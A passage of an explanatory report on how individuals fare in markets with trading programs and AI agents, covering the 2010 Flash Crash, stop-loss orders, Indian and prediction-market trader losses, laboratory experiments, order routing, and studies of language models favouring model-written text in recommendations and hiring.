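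The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Early slides for the Kirilenko study, also called *The Flash Crash*, state that these traders did not cause the crash, but the published article avoids drawing causal conclusions from its statistics. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC at the time, was more critical. According to ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011), she said that high-frequency traders were net sellers, took liquidity from the market and had a "very profitable day". These accounts are compatible, since a group of traders can deepen a fall that somebody else started. In other crashes, high-frequency traders may have started the fall themselves. *HFT Bibliography* (2019) quotes a study by Bellia and colleagues, which found that high-frequency traders initiated about 70% of the crashes it examined.

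The official explanation seems right, though incomplete. A seller that ignored the price sold about six times as much before the pause as intermediaries could hold. The limit on what they could hold existed every day, and a large enough order was bound to reach it eventually.

### How a safety order becomes a trap

Although the futures recovered after the pause, hundreds of individual shares and funds kept falling. Many firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firms then had to work out, among other things, whether the prices were errors and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with only one half of a paired position. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but the SEC later called these decisions, taken together, "extremely disruptive".

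Retail traders were badly placed when this happened. Brokers often send their customers' orders to firms that fill them privately, but WatersTechnology reports that during the disruption these firms passed most orders on to the exchanges. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010), Schapiro estimates that private venues' share of trading fell from 30% to 10% at the height of the disruption. The orders therefore reached the public order books just as the offers there were disappearing.

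Some order books still contained stub quotes, which are prices that nobody is expected to accept, such as a bid of one cent. Certain market makers posted them because they had to quote both a bid and an offer at all times. Bids for shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and the shares recovered seconds later. Someone whose order arrived at the wrong moment could sell a $40 share for a penny.

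Many individuals had orders waiting that could do exactly that. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Suppose a person owns 100 shares worth $40 each and sets the level at $36. When the price reaches $36, the instruction turns into a market order, with no minimum price. Here is the book for that share on a calm day and in a crash:

| Bids on a calm day | Bids in a crash |
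|---|---|
| 300 shares at $35.99 | 20 shares at $34.00 |
| 500 shares at $35.98 | 30 shares at $25.00 |
| 900 shares at $35.95 | 5,000 shares at $0.01 |

On the calm day the person receives $3,599. In the crash, the order sells 20 shares at $34, 30 at $25 and the last 50 at a cent, for a total of $1,430.50. It also sets off every other stop-loss order between $36 and one cent, and those orders push the price down in the same way. The person wanted protection from a company losing value, but the order reacts to any low price, even one caused only by a lack of buyers. (A version with a minimum price avoids this, though it may then fail to sell in a real decline.)

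Schapiro estimated that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered between 2:30 and 3:00. She calculated that individuals would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. This was an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the actual loss. In a Marketplace (2011) programme, the interviewer told her that some listeners had also received large tax bills, because an automatic sale counts as a sale even if the owner buys the shares back a minute later.

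More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many came from retail customers' orders. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but a person who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got no relief. Exchange-traded funds, which usually follow an index, accounted for about 70% of the securities with cancelled trades. The preliminary report makes it possible to estimate how many trades in these funds fell just short of the 60% threshold for cancellation.

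| Sale price of fund shares, compared with 2:40 p.m. | Trades | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 60% lower | about 21,700 | about $219 million |
| 60% to 100% lower | about 11,100 | about $8 million |

So for every trade in these funds that was low enough to cancel, about two others stood at prices more than 10% down. The lasting losses came from those trades, not from the one-cent sales that made the headlines. Not all of the sellers were individuals. Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, made most of the sales at stub prices, which suggests that many of the penny trades came through professional firms, perhaps while filling customers' orders.

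### The same failure in 2015 and 2025

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in China, American shares opened sharply lower. Exchange-traded funds again fell much further than the shares they held, and one large fund of dividend-paying companies briefly lost about a third of its price. By then exchanges had automatic pauses for individual securities, which stopped trading nearly 1,300 times that day. The pauses prevented one-cent trades, but they also made it harder for market makers to work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held weren't trading. Stop-loss orders once more sold people's holdings near the bottom, and early the next year the New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting them.

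The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 involved forced sales instead. Many customers had borrowed to enlarge their bets. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's program sells the position a little before that point. *Leverage, forced asset sales and market stability*, a review for the British government, warns that such sales can lower the price and force more sales. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of borrowed positions within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

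A share owner can choose not to use a stop-loss order, but the crypto customers had accepted automatic sale as a condition of borrowing. They also couldn't count on a general rule for cancelling trades at absurd prices, although the exchange Binance compensated some of its customers. People who owned bitcoin without borrowing could wait, and so could people in 2010 who had no orders in the market. In all three crashes, the people most exposed were those who had let a simple program sell for them at any price.

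### Whether people would have stayed

Liquidity can also vanish when people run the market, as they still did on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in one day. Hendershott and colleagues recall that dealers on the Nasdaq market refused to answer their phones. The replacement of human market makers therefore does not fully explain these failures, although WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* drew that lesson from the 2010 crash, describing the old specialists as a market of last resort.

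Computers also played a part in the 1987 crash, on the selling side. Large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell to limit their losses, much as a stop-loss order does for an individual. Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, recalls running such programs at Morgan Stanley for clients including Chrysler, Ford and Gillette. As in 2010, sellers following a rule wanted to sell far more than the intermediaries were willing to buy, and the market crashed even though many of those intermediaries were human.

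*Man vs. Machine*, by Raman, Robe and Yadav, compares human and algorithmic traders on India's National Stock Exchange. Nobody there has a duty to supply liquidity, which makes the comparison fairer because both groups are equally free to leave. The paper uses data from May 2006, before the exchange allowed algorithms, and May 2012, when people and algorithms traded side by side, and it matches traders of the same type. During unusually long spells of volatility, lopsided orders or wide spreads, the algorithmic traders cut back their trading and their new offers much more than the manual traders did. They also withdrew from shares that were trading normally when another company of similar size was in trouble.

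Raman and colleagues found that algorithmic traders normally had better information than manual ones but lost this advantage at the times when they withdrew, which suggests that the programs weren't simply quicker to detect the danger. They argue that a program can't interpret an event its designers never imagined, so the designers have it stop, while a person can try to work out what is going on. They also cite their earlier work on American energy futures, which found that when the market was under stress, floor traders traded more with customers, while the electronic traders who replaced them withdrew. Two months of data from one country can't settle the matter, but this is better evidence for human market makers than the memory of the specialists, and it fits badly with the story of the unanswered phones.

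Besides being human, the specialists had different obligations from today's firms. Schapiro explains that they had the best access to the market and in return had to supply liquidity, keep prices from jumping and refrain from selling aggressively into a fall. The E-mini market imposed no such duties on anyone. *HFT Bibliography* quotes research by Bessembinder and colleagues, who found that stricter duties for market makers were associated with narrower spreads in American shares. But a duty achieves little if its wording lets firms meet it with stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent. Even a strict duty can't make a firm buy more than it can pay for, and the contracts sold before the pause in 2010 were worth about $1.9 billion.

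Investigators don't appear to have traced any comparable crash to AI agents. If Raman and colleagues are right about why algorithms withdraw, agents that can read the news might have less reason to, because they could check whether anything had happened to justify the price. Checking could also help the people they represent. A customer who tells an agent to sell if a share falls by 10% could in effect be placing a stop-loss order, with the same faults. But the customer could also tell the agent to check first whether related shares have fallen and how many buyers are left, and to wait a few minutes if the price looks wrong. In May 2010, waiting half an hour would have been long enough for most share prices to recover.

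## Whether people gain or lose money among machines

Crashes like the one in May 2010 are rare, and people who trade alongside machines have more at stake on ordinary days. The most complete data on their results comes from India, where the regulator has every trader's results, and from prediction markets, some of which publish every trade. In both places, most individuals lose money, and firms or accounts that trade automatically make most of the profit. It is harder to tell whether the machines cause these losses, because amateurs also lost to professionals when the professionals were people.

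### Who won and who lost in India

Patankar and Rath (2026), in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, used records from SEBI, India's securities regulator, to study trading in equity derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index. They found that 87.7% of individual traders lost money after costs in the year to March 2026. Individual traders, including those who made money, lost an average of ₹117,000, or about $1,300 at roughly 90 rupees to the dollar. Among the traders for whom SEBI had income data, about three-quarters declared less than ₹500,000 a year, roughly $5,600.

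Before costs, whatever one trader loses in this market another trader gains, so the results of all the groups add up to zero:

| Group | Gain or loss before costs, year to March 2026 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −₹722 billion | −$8.0 billion |
| Proprietary firms | +₹445 billion | +$4.9 billion |
| Foreign investors | +₹139 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Companies, trusts and others | +₹81 billion | +$0.9 billion |
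| Partnerships | +₹30 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| Mutual funds | +₹26 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| Banks, insurers and similar | +₹2 billion | under $0.1 billion |

Proprietary firms trade with their own money. They account for about 60% of turnover and supply most of the liquidity, so an individual who accepts a standing offer is usually dealing with one of them.

Individuals also paid about ₹250 billion ($2.8 billion) in brokers' fees, taxes and other charges, more than a quarter of their total loss after costs. No human or machine trader won that money. Excluding these charges, 82.1% of individuals lost money.

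### How much of the money went to machines

Over the two years to March 2026, what SEBI calls "algo entities" made 99% of the profits of proprietary firms and foreign investors. A firm counts as an algo entity for the whole year if it places a single order by algorithm, and all of its profits for that year are included, even if its staff made every other decision themselves. The 99% may therefore include profits from human decisions.

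The label barely distinguishes foreign investors from one another, because 372 out of 432 had it in the latest year. It is more informative for proprietary firms, since fewer than half (323 out of 693) had placed an algorithmic order, and those that hadn't earned only about 1% of the group's profits. But size could explain much of that gap. The ten busiest proprietary firms made about three-quarters of the group's profits, and a firm that big will almost certainly have placed at least one algorithmic order, whatever the source of its success.

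Patankar and Rath also apply the label to the other groups, with some odd results:

| Group | "Algo entities", two years to March 2026 | Everyone else in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary firms | +₹895 billion | +₹10 billion |
| Foreign investors | +₹447 billion | +₹3 billion |
| Mutual funds | +₹82 billion | 0 |
| Individuals | −₹517 billion | −₹1,184 billion |

Individuals with the label lost ₹517 billion ($5.7 billion), or 30% of all individuals' losses, although only about 15% of individuals had the label in the second year. These losses may not reflect the use of algorithms, because many of these people never chose to use one. Some customers take positions that they have to close by the end of the day. If they haven't done so by about 3:20 p.m., the broker's program does it for them, and the exchange may record the order as algorithmic. The label therefore partly picks out day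 traders, which could explain the group's heavy losses.

The mutual funds are a reminder that "people" were on both sides. Savers own these funds, and all of the funds' profits fell under the algo label, so represented participants gained in a market where direct participants lost heavily. (Some of the gain may only have made up for losses on shares that the funds held, because investors often use derivatives as insurance.)

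The type of contract also mattered. In the year to March 2026, 62% of individuals who traded index futures lost money on them, compared with 87% of those who traded index options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price until a fixed date, and it expires worthless if the market price doesn't move far enough. Index options are cheap on their last day, when a small move in the index can multiply their value or wipe it out. That day accounted for 59% of the turnover. Algorithms trade both futures and options, so their presence alone can't explain the difference. The people who choose options may also be less experienced.

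### Bots on prediction markets

Evidence from other markets also suggests that fast firms do well. *Speed Traps*, a laboratory study described below, cites research by Baron and colleagues, who found that high-frequency traders earn substantial profits and outperform slower participants. But the slower participants include banks and pension funds as well as individuals, so this finding doesn't show how much individuals lose to programs. To measure that, researchers need records of both individuals and programs.

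Prediction markets come close to providing the data needed to tell whether people gain or lose money among machines. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a 60% chance. Polymarket, one of the largest, records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can add up an account's profits. However, the record doesn't show who owns the account or whether a program runs it.

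*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an April 2026 Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, examined every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. They labelled an account a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 in total. The bots gained $131 million, and the other accounts lost the same amount. The labels are educated guesses, since a very busy person would count as a bot and a program that traded twice a day wouldn't. But the two groups traded at very different rates. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, while the other accounts averaged 2.2.

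Most bots lost money too. Bots as a group made a profit because of a small number of very successful accounts, mainly 823 that had each made more than $100,000.

The definition of a bot comes from economist Joshua Della Vedova, whose own study covers 222 million trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, he found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The prices they paid explain the difference. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents at first and 85 cents a week later, after news made the event likely. Someone who buys such contracts at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents per contract. Someone who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents, because each correct pick earns only 15 cents and each wrong one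 loses 85.

On average, bots bought more than eight days before the outcome was settled, and casual traders about three days before. This difference in timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage, and better prices on individual trades accounted for the rest. People can buy a contract a week early without the superhuman reflexes that sniping requires. But they can't easily watch hundreds of contracts at once for a cheap one, and the bots did spread their trades over a wider range of markets.

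Some profits depend more directly on automation. If a bet that a candidate will win costs 46 cents and a bet that the same candidate will lose costs 52 cents, whoever buys both pays 98 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Programs search constantly for such mismatches. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) found very large players with bot-like behaviour among those who profited from mismatches on Polymarket, and the most successful account made about $2 million.

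Most users had little at stake. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 58% of Polymarket traders gained or lost less than $100 over six weeks, while 9% lost more than $1,000 and 7% gained more than $1,000. The average trader in the study lost less than $2, but the average would be close to zero even if a few programs took money from everybody else, because one side's loss is the other side's gain.

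### Losses that nobody can pin on a machine

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, doesn't publish results by account, so estimates of what people lose there rest on rougher assumptions. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that retail traders lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, just under 2% of the $32 billion traded. It counts everyone who accepted a standing offer as a retail trader. Professionals post most of the offers, but programs also accept offers, as they always do when sniping. If those programs made money, ordinary users lost more than the estimate.

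There is better evidence that posting offers pays more than accepting them. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that successful traders mostly used limit orders, which post offers, while unsuccessful traders mostly used market orders, which accept them. The top 1% of the winners took 76.5% of the profits. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from bets on the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States.

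*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups people who bet on elections at Kalshi by how often they traded:

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

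Only the busiest group made money. Some of its members presumably used programs, but others may have followed politics all day, and the figures don't distinguish between them. People who traded only once did very badly, and the paper compares their bets to votes cast with money. Someone who bets $20 on a favourite candidate out of loyalty will probably lose it whether the other side of the bet is a person or a program.

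Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", and that the resulting profits go to market makers. Traders who systematically overpay for "yes" lose money whether the seller is a person or a program, though a program may be the cheapest way to keep offering them the bet.

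### Whether people would have lost anyway

Individuals were losing to professionals long before trading algorithms were common. The best-known evidence is from Taiwan, where Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean found that individual investors lost heavily to institutions in the late 1990s. The exchange still executed orders in batches, so speed could not have mattered much. Patankar and Rath cite similar results from elsewhere. About 67% of the American day traders in a study published in 2003 lost money, as did about 75% of the individuals who day-traded index futures in South Korea.

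These figures are lower than India's 87.7%, but the studies cover different contracts and count losses over different periods, so the difference doesn't show that machines made things worse. The figures do show that most amateurs who trade often can expect to lose, even against people. If high-frequency firms left India, human professionals would presumably take over much of their business and profits, and individuals might also pay wider spreads.

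Isolating the effect of machines on people's earnings would require following the same people trading the same contracts, first against human professionals and then against programs, with nothing else changing. The closest practical test would be an exchange that allowed algorithms in some contracts before others. The New York Stock Exchange did something similar with its quoting software in 2003, but Hendershott and colleagues used the change to study spreads, not what individuals earned. A full account would need both, since a person can save one cent on the spread and lose two cents to a program with better information.

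India's records can't provide this comparison because the number of individual traders there roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and many of the newcomers would have lost money in any market. Phone apps had made trading easier, and exchanges had introduced options that expired every week. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the same problem in prediction markets, where automation, formal incentives for market makers and changes in who trades tend to arrive together and need to be measured separately. It also predicts that the benefits of professional firms will appear first in the prices people get when they trade, and raises the question of whether the slowest and smallest traders will receive any of them.

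A sudden rule change can make such a comparison possible. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied one on Polymarket in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, although it concerned manipulation, not automation. Polymarket sells contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Until August 2026, the outcome depended on the price at a single moment. Someone who had bet on a rise could buy a lot of bitcoin in the last ten seconds, push the price just above its starting level and win the bet.

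Dai and colleagues estimate that this happened in about 1,600 of the five-minute rounds over two months. In those rounds, 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million, while retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. Polymarket then began using the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. Accounts that had made $7.4 million from such rounds in the 79 days before the switch made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. The researchers chose these accounts because they had been profitable, so some decline was likely anyway, but the bursts of last-second trading also largely disappeared. The change to the contract stopped nearly all of this profit, whether the accounts belonged to programs or to people.

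### People against programs in the laboratory

*Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, surveys experiments that replace people with programs and keep everything else the same. Most of these markets use the permit system from Cartlidge and Cliff's experiments, so everyone can make a profit, unlike in India's derivatives market. A person who does worse than a program therefore earns less but doesn't necessarily lose money.

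Das and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2001, with six people and six programs, half of each buying and half selling. The people earned about 20% less than the programs, which were of two kinds, both simple.

The first kind, called ZIP, has a target profit that it raises or lowers in response to the market. A ZIP seller with a target price of 250 raises it a little after a sale at 260 and lowers it a little after a sale at 240. The second kind, called GD, uses recent bids and offers to estimate how likely the market is to accept each price. Suppose a GD buyer can pay up to 280 and estimates that a bid of 250 has a 50% chance of success, 260 a 90% chance and 270 a 100% chance. The expected profits are 15, 18 and 10, so it bids 260.

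Gjerstad's 2007 experiment varied how long GD programs waited before placing a new order. The programs that waited longer earned the most, those that waited less came second, and people came last. But human buyers did about as well as automated buyers, and human sellers brought down the human average.

Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020), in *Speed Traps*, tested how much these results depend on market design. They recruited 746 students in Wuhan and ran 17 versions of the experiment, each with eight trading rounds of two and a half minutes. Fast ZIP programs acted about once a second, and slow ones about every five seconds.

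With three people and three fast programs on each side, as in the experiment by Das and colleagues, the result was almost a tie. The programs took 49.96% of the available gains and the people 48.97%. The differences were larger when buyers and sellers were counted separately. Human buyers earned less than fast programs with the same permits, and human sellers earned more. Peng and colleagues suggest that impatient sellers asked for too little at the start of a round and that fast buyers accepted those prices before any person could. The human buyers improved with experience, and the gap shrank with every round.

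Against slow programs, the people came out ahead, with 51.05% of the gains to the programs' 47.34%. The results changed far more when all the programs were on one side of the market and all the people on the other:

| Sellers | Buyers | Sellers' share of the gains | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | Six people | 48.7% | 50.2% |
| Six people | Six fast programs | 78.9% | 17.5% |
| Six fast programs | Six people | 14.3% | 83.8% |
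| Six people | Six slow programs | 45.1% | 53.4% |
| Six slow programs | Six people | 43.5% | 55.2% |

The people took about four-fifths of the gains from trade with the fast programs, whether they were buying or selling. When six fast programs selling to people fail to find a buyer, they keep lowering their prices, so the buyers only have to wait. Patience also mattered when there was one seller. A person selling to six other people took 76% of the gains. In the same position, a slow program took 86% and a fast program took only 33%.

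The students' advantage shrank over the rounds. The researchers estimate that human sellers facing fast programs earned about 810 units more in the first round than they would have against people, but only about 460 more in the eighth. Each round had 2,110 units to earn. The advantage might have shrunk further in a longer experiment.

### When people are heavily outnumbered

In most of these experiments, people made up at least half of the market. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Feldman and Friedman (2010) that came closer to an agent-dominated environment. Its large markets had either one person and 29 programs or five people and 25 programs. Traders bought and sold a risky asset whose price could crash, and the programs gradually adjusted their holdings according to what they expected to earn.

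The people generally earned less than the programs, but they sometimes lost less in crashes. One likely reason is that they sold faster after a loss. This seems to conflict with the Indian evidence that human traders kept supplying liquidity under stress when algorithms withdrew. Both findings can be right, because a trader who sells quickly in a crash saves money but pushes the price down further for everyone else. With 25 or more programs in the market, though, the people had no clear effect on its stability.

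Being alone among programs isn't always a disadvantage. Tai and colleagues (2018) put one person in a market with programs that either bid at random or learned as they went. People earned more among the programs that learned than among the random bidders. Against the same programs, people with better working memory earned more, especially in more complicated markets.

### Why the results differ, and what they suggest about AI agents

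The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Fast programs do well when they can be the first to exploit someone else's mistake, such as a seller asking for too little, but they do badly when the other side can wait. A market with programs on both sides offers many quick bargains, while the outcome in a market with all the programs on one side depends mainly on who is more patient. The type of program also matters, since GD programs consider whether an offer is likely to succeed and ZIP programs don't. People also need time to learn, which is why Bao and colleagues find that programs tend to be furthest ahead early on.

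A simpler reason why people did better in some laboratories than they do in India or on Polymarket is that some experiments kept bad programs running. In Wuhan, the researchers ran a program for all eight rounds even though it gave away four-fifths of the gains. A trading firm would have switched it off. The profits in real markets come from programs that have survived and that their owners keep improving. Most of Polymarket's bots lost money, but their owners can switch them off.

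Current AI agents are far more capable than the programs in these experiments. Unlike a ZIP program, an agent built on a language model can work out that the buyers are waiting for it to give in, remember that they did the same in the last round, and read an instruction to hold out for 250. People would therefore probably do worse against such agents than they did in the laboratory, particularly where they won by waiting.

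But newer agents can still be impatient. The AI agents in Microsoft's simulated marketplace strongly favoured the first offer they received, which a seller could exploit much as the students exploited the fast programs. The opportunity would probably not last long, because a company that noticed its customers overpaying could change the instructions for all of its agents overnight. Each person who had profited from the mistake would then have to find a new one.

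## How agents sort, outbargain and overcharge people

A standing offer on an exchange has the same price for everyone, so a program selling there can't charge a person more than it charges another program. Away from an exchange, a program can often identify or infer who it is dealing with, and it can offer some people worse terms. Dealers' programs separate people's orders from everyone else's. AI models that choose between offers may favor those written by other models. In direct bargaining, a strong agent can get a better price from a weak one. Sellers' programs can also learn to keep prices high for all their customers.

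### Why dealers pay for retail orders

In the United States, brokers usually send orders from phone apps to a wholesaler rather than straight to an exchange. A wholesaler is a dealer whose programs fill customers' orders privately, and many wholesalers pay brokers for the orders. A dealer's spread has to cover its losses to better-informed customers, such as a trading firm that may have good reason to expect a share price to rise in the next minute. Someone who invests part of each month's salary rarely has such information, so their orders are among the most valuable to the dealer.

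Suppose that 100 orders for one share each reach a market, half of them from retail traders. Another 25 come from traders who know which way the price is about to move, and each of these costs the dealer 4 cents, or $1 in total. If all 100 customers share that cost, the dealer breaks even with a half-spread of 1 cent. Now wholesalers take away the 50 retail orders. The informed orders still cost $1, but only 50 customers remain to cover it, so the half-spread on the exchange rises to 2 cents. What retail traders pay then depends on the wholesalers:

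| | Retail traders pay | Everyone else pays | Dealers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market for all orders | 1 cent | 1 cent | 0 |
| Wholesalers charge 1.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 2 cents | 75 cents |
| Wholesalers charge 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 2 cents | 25 cents |

At 1.5 cents, the broker can truthfully tell its customers that they got an "improvement" on the exchange's price, but they pay 50% more than before because the sorting widened the spread on the exchange. At 0.5 cents, the customers are better off than before, at the expense of the funds and firms that still trade on the exchange. These include pension funds, so a customer who saves a little on trades may also lose a little from their pension.

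Sorting therefore helps retail traders only if wholesalers compete hard for their orders, and the evidence suggests that they don't. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, placed 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers. Before any commission, buying and then selling cost an average of 0.07% in the cheapest account ($7 on $10,000 of shares) and 0.46% in the most expensive ($46). The gap arose because wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. The payments that brokers received didn't explain the gap, so picking a broker that takes no such payments doesn't guarantee a good price.

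Customers can hardly shop around because they don't see what the same order would have cost elsewhere. Schwarz called the difference between brokers "huge, and nobody knows it" in WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022). Brokers could shop around for their customers, but most don't. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) studied 150,000 trades in *Who Is Minding the Store?* and found that most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders, even though some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker's customers. In their simulation, sending orders to the wholesalers with the best record cut trading costs by 34%. When a new wholesaler entered the market, the existing ones cut their customers' costs by 14%, which they presumably could have done earlier.

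These studies compare retail traders with each other and show that a person's price depends heavily on how a dealer's program classifies their broker. They don't show what everyone would pay if all orders met in one market, so we can't tell from them which row of the table describes the United States.

AI agents could upset this arrangement. If the agents that Robinhood's customers use are good at trading on news, their orders will start to cost wholesalers money. The wholesalers would then have a reason to offer worse prices to all of Robinhood's customers, including those who place their own orders, unless they can tell agents' orders from people's.

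### Whether models prefer what models write

Unlike a dealer who sorts people deliberately, a language model that helps someone choose a product may treat sellers unequally without being asked to. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a description written by a person, and the researchers had language models write another. For the products, the models worked from a list of facts taken from the human version, so both texts advertised the same thing. The researchers then asked a model which of the two items it would recommend, and asked again with the order reversed.

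A preference for the machine's text wouldn't be a bias if that text were simply better. So the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. These are the results for descriptions by GPT-4:

| | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

With text from the weaker GPT-3.5, the gap for products was still wide (66% against 29%), but the gap for films vanished. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item. The gaps for papers and films could easily shrink with more judges, but a gap of more than 50 points for products is harder to attribute to the small sample. Some models tended to pick whichever text came first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so this pulls the results towards 50% and is more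 likely to have hidden a preference than to have created one.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model favours its own writing or all of them like the same style. The five models in the experiment both wrote and judged. On products, they chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time, and another model's text over the human text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference for their own text was about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. A description written by one popular model therefore appeals to the others about equally, so a seller doesn't need to guess which model the customer uses.

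Laurito and colleagues call the cost of this a "gate tax", meaning that people have to pay for a good model or lose business to those who do. The tax costs little for anyone who already uses a free chatbot. It would become serious if companies kept the most persuasive models to themselves, a scenario the researchers call speculative.

Language models that screen job applicants may favor their own writing over the applicant's. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Models rewrote only the opening summary, then each model chose between its own version and the original. After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features of the text, the study found that the larger models chose their own version 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the original. A gap of 82 points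 means that the model chose its own version 91% of the time and the person's 9%. The models often chose their own version even when human annotators thought the original was better, although only three annotators judged each comparison.

The researchers also simulated shortlists. Five candidates each entered two résumés, one with the original summary and one with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten. Depending on the occupation, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. This advantage is over people who used no model, though Xu and colleagues describe it as an advantage for candidates who use the same model as the employer. When GPT-4o chose between its own summaries and those by DeepSeek-V3, it more often chose DeepSeek's. Using any good model probably matters more than using the employer's,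 which fits Żatuchin's result.

In the main comparison, the models received only the two summaries. An employer's program that also reads a candidate's work history has better information, so the bias in real hiring could be much weaker.

Telling the models to ignore who had written a résumé helped one of them a lot and the other two only a little:

| | No fix | Instruction to ignore the author | Vote with two small models |
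|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

If coin tosses had replaced the two small models in the vote, GPT-4o's gap would still have halved, to 41 points, because the random votes would often have overruled GPT-4o. Part of the improvement from voting may therefore be noise, which also makes the shortlist worse.

Asking a model whether it is biased doesn't help much either. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when given both track records and made to bet on either the human or the algorithm, the same models tended to choose the algorithm, even when the human had done better. Smaller models were more likely to make this mistake.

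These preferences hurt people who write for themselves, either by choice or because they lack access to a model. People who have something good to offer but little skill at describing it gain, as long as they get help. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which software that improved job seekers' résumés also raised their chances of being hired.

### When people favour people

An agent can also cost its owner money if the other side dislikes dealing with machines. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points that were worth money. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all were human, so any difference came from the label alone.

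In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human, 73 pence a round against 88. Players with the human label who faced one opponent of each kind made opening offers of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Exclusion from deals explained less than a third of the earnings gap, and worse terms within deals explained the rest. For half of the groups, the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person, but this made no clear difference to how people treated it.

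This penalty should matter less as agents take over, because fewer of the parties they bargain with will be people. The experiment offers some support for this, since the gap was 22 pence when two of the three players were labelled human and 12 pence when two were labelled AI. But while people are still the majority, someone who sends an agent to bargain with them may get less than someone who bargains in person.

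### What a stronger agent is worth

If both sides send agents, the quality of the agent can put someone at a disadvantage, even if the writing style and the label don't. The AI company Anthropic tested this on its own staff in *Project Deal* (2026). Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about things they wanted to sell or buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in the office's chat system without consulting their owners.

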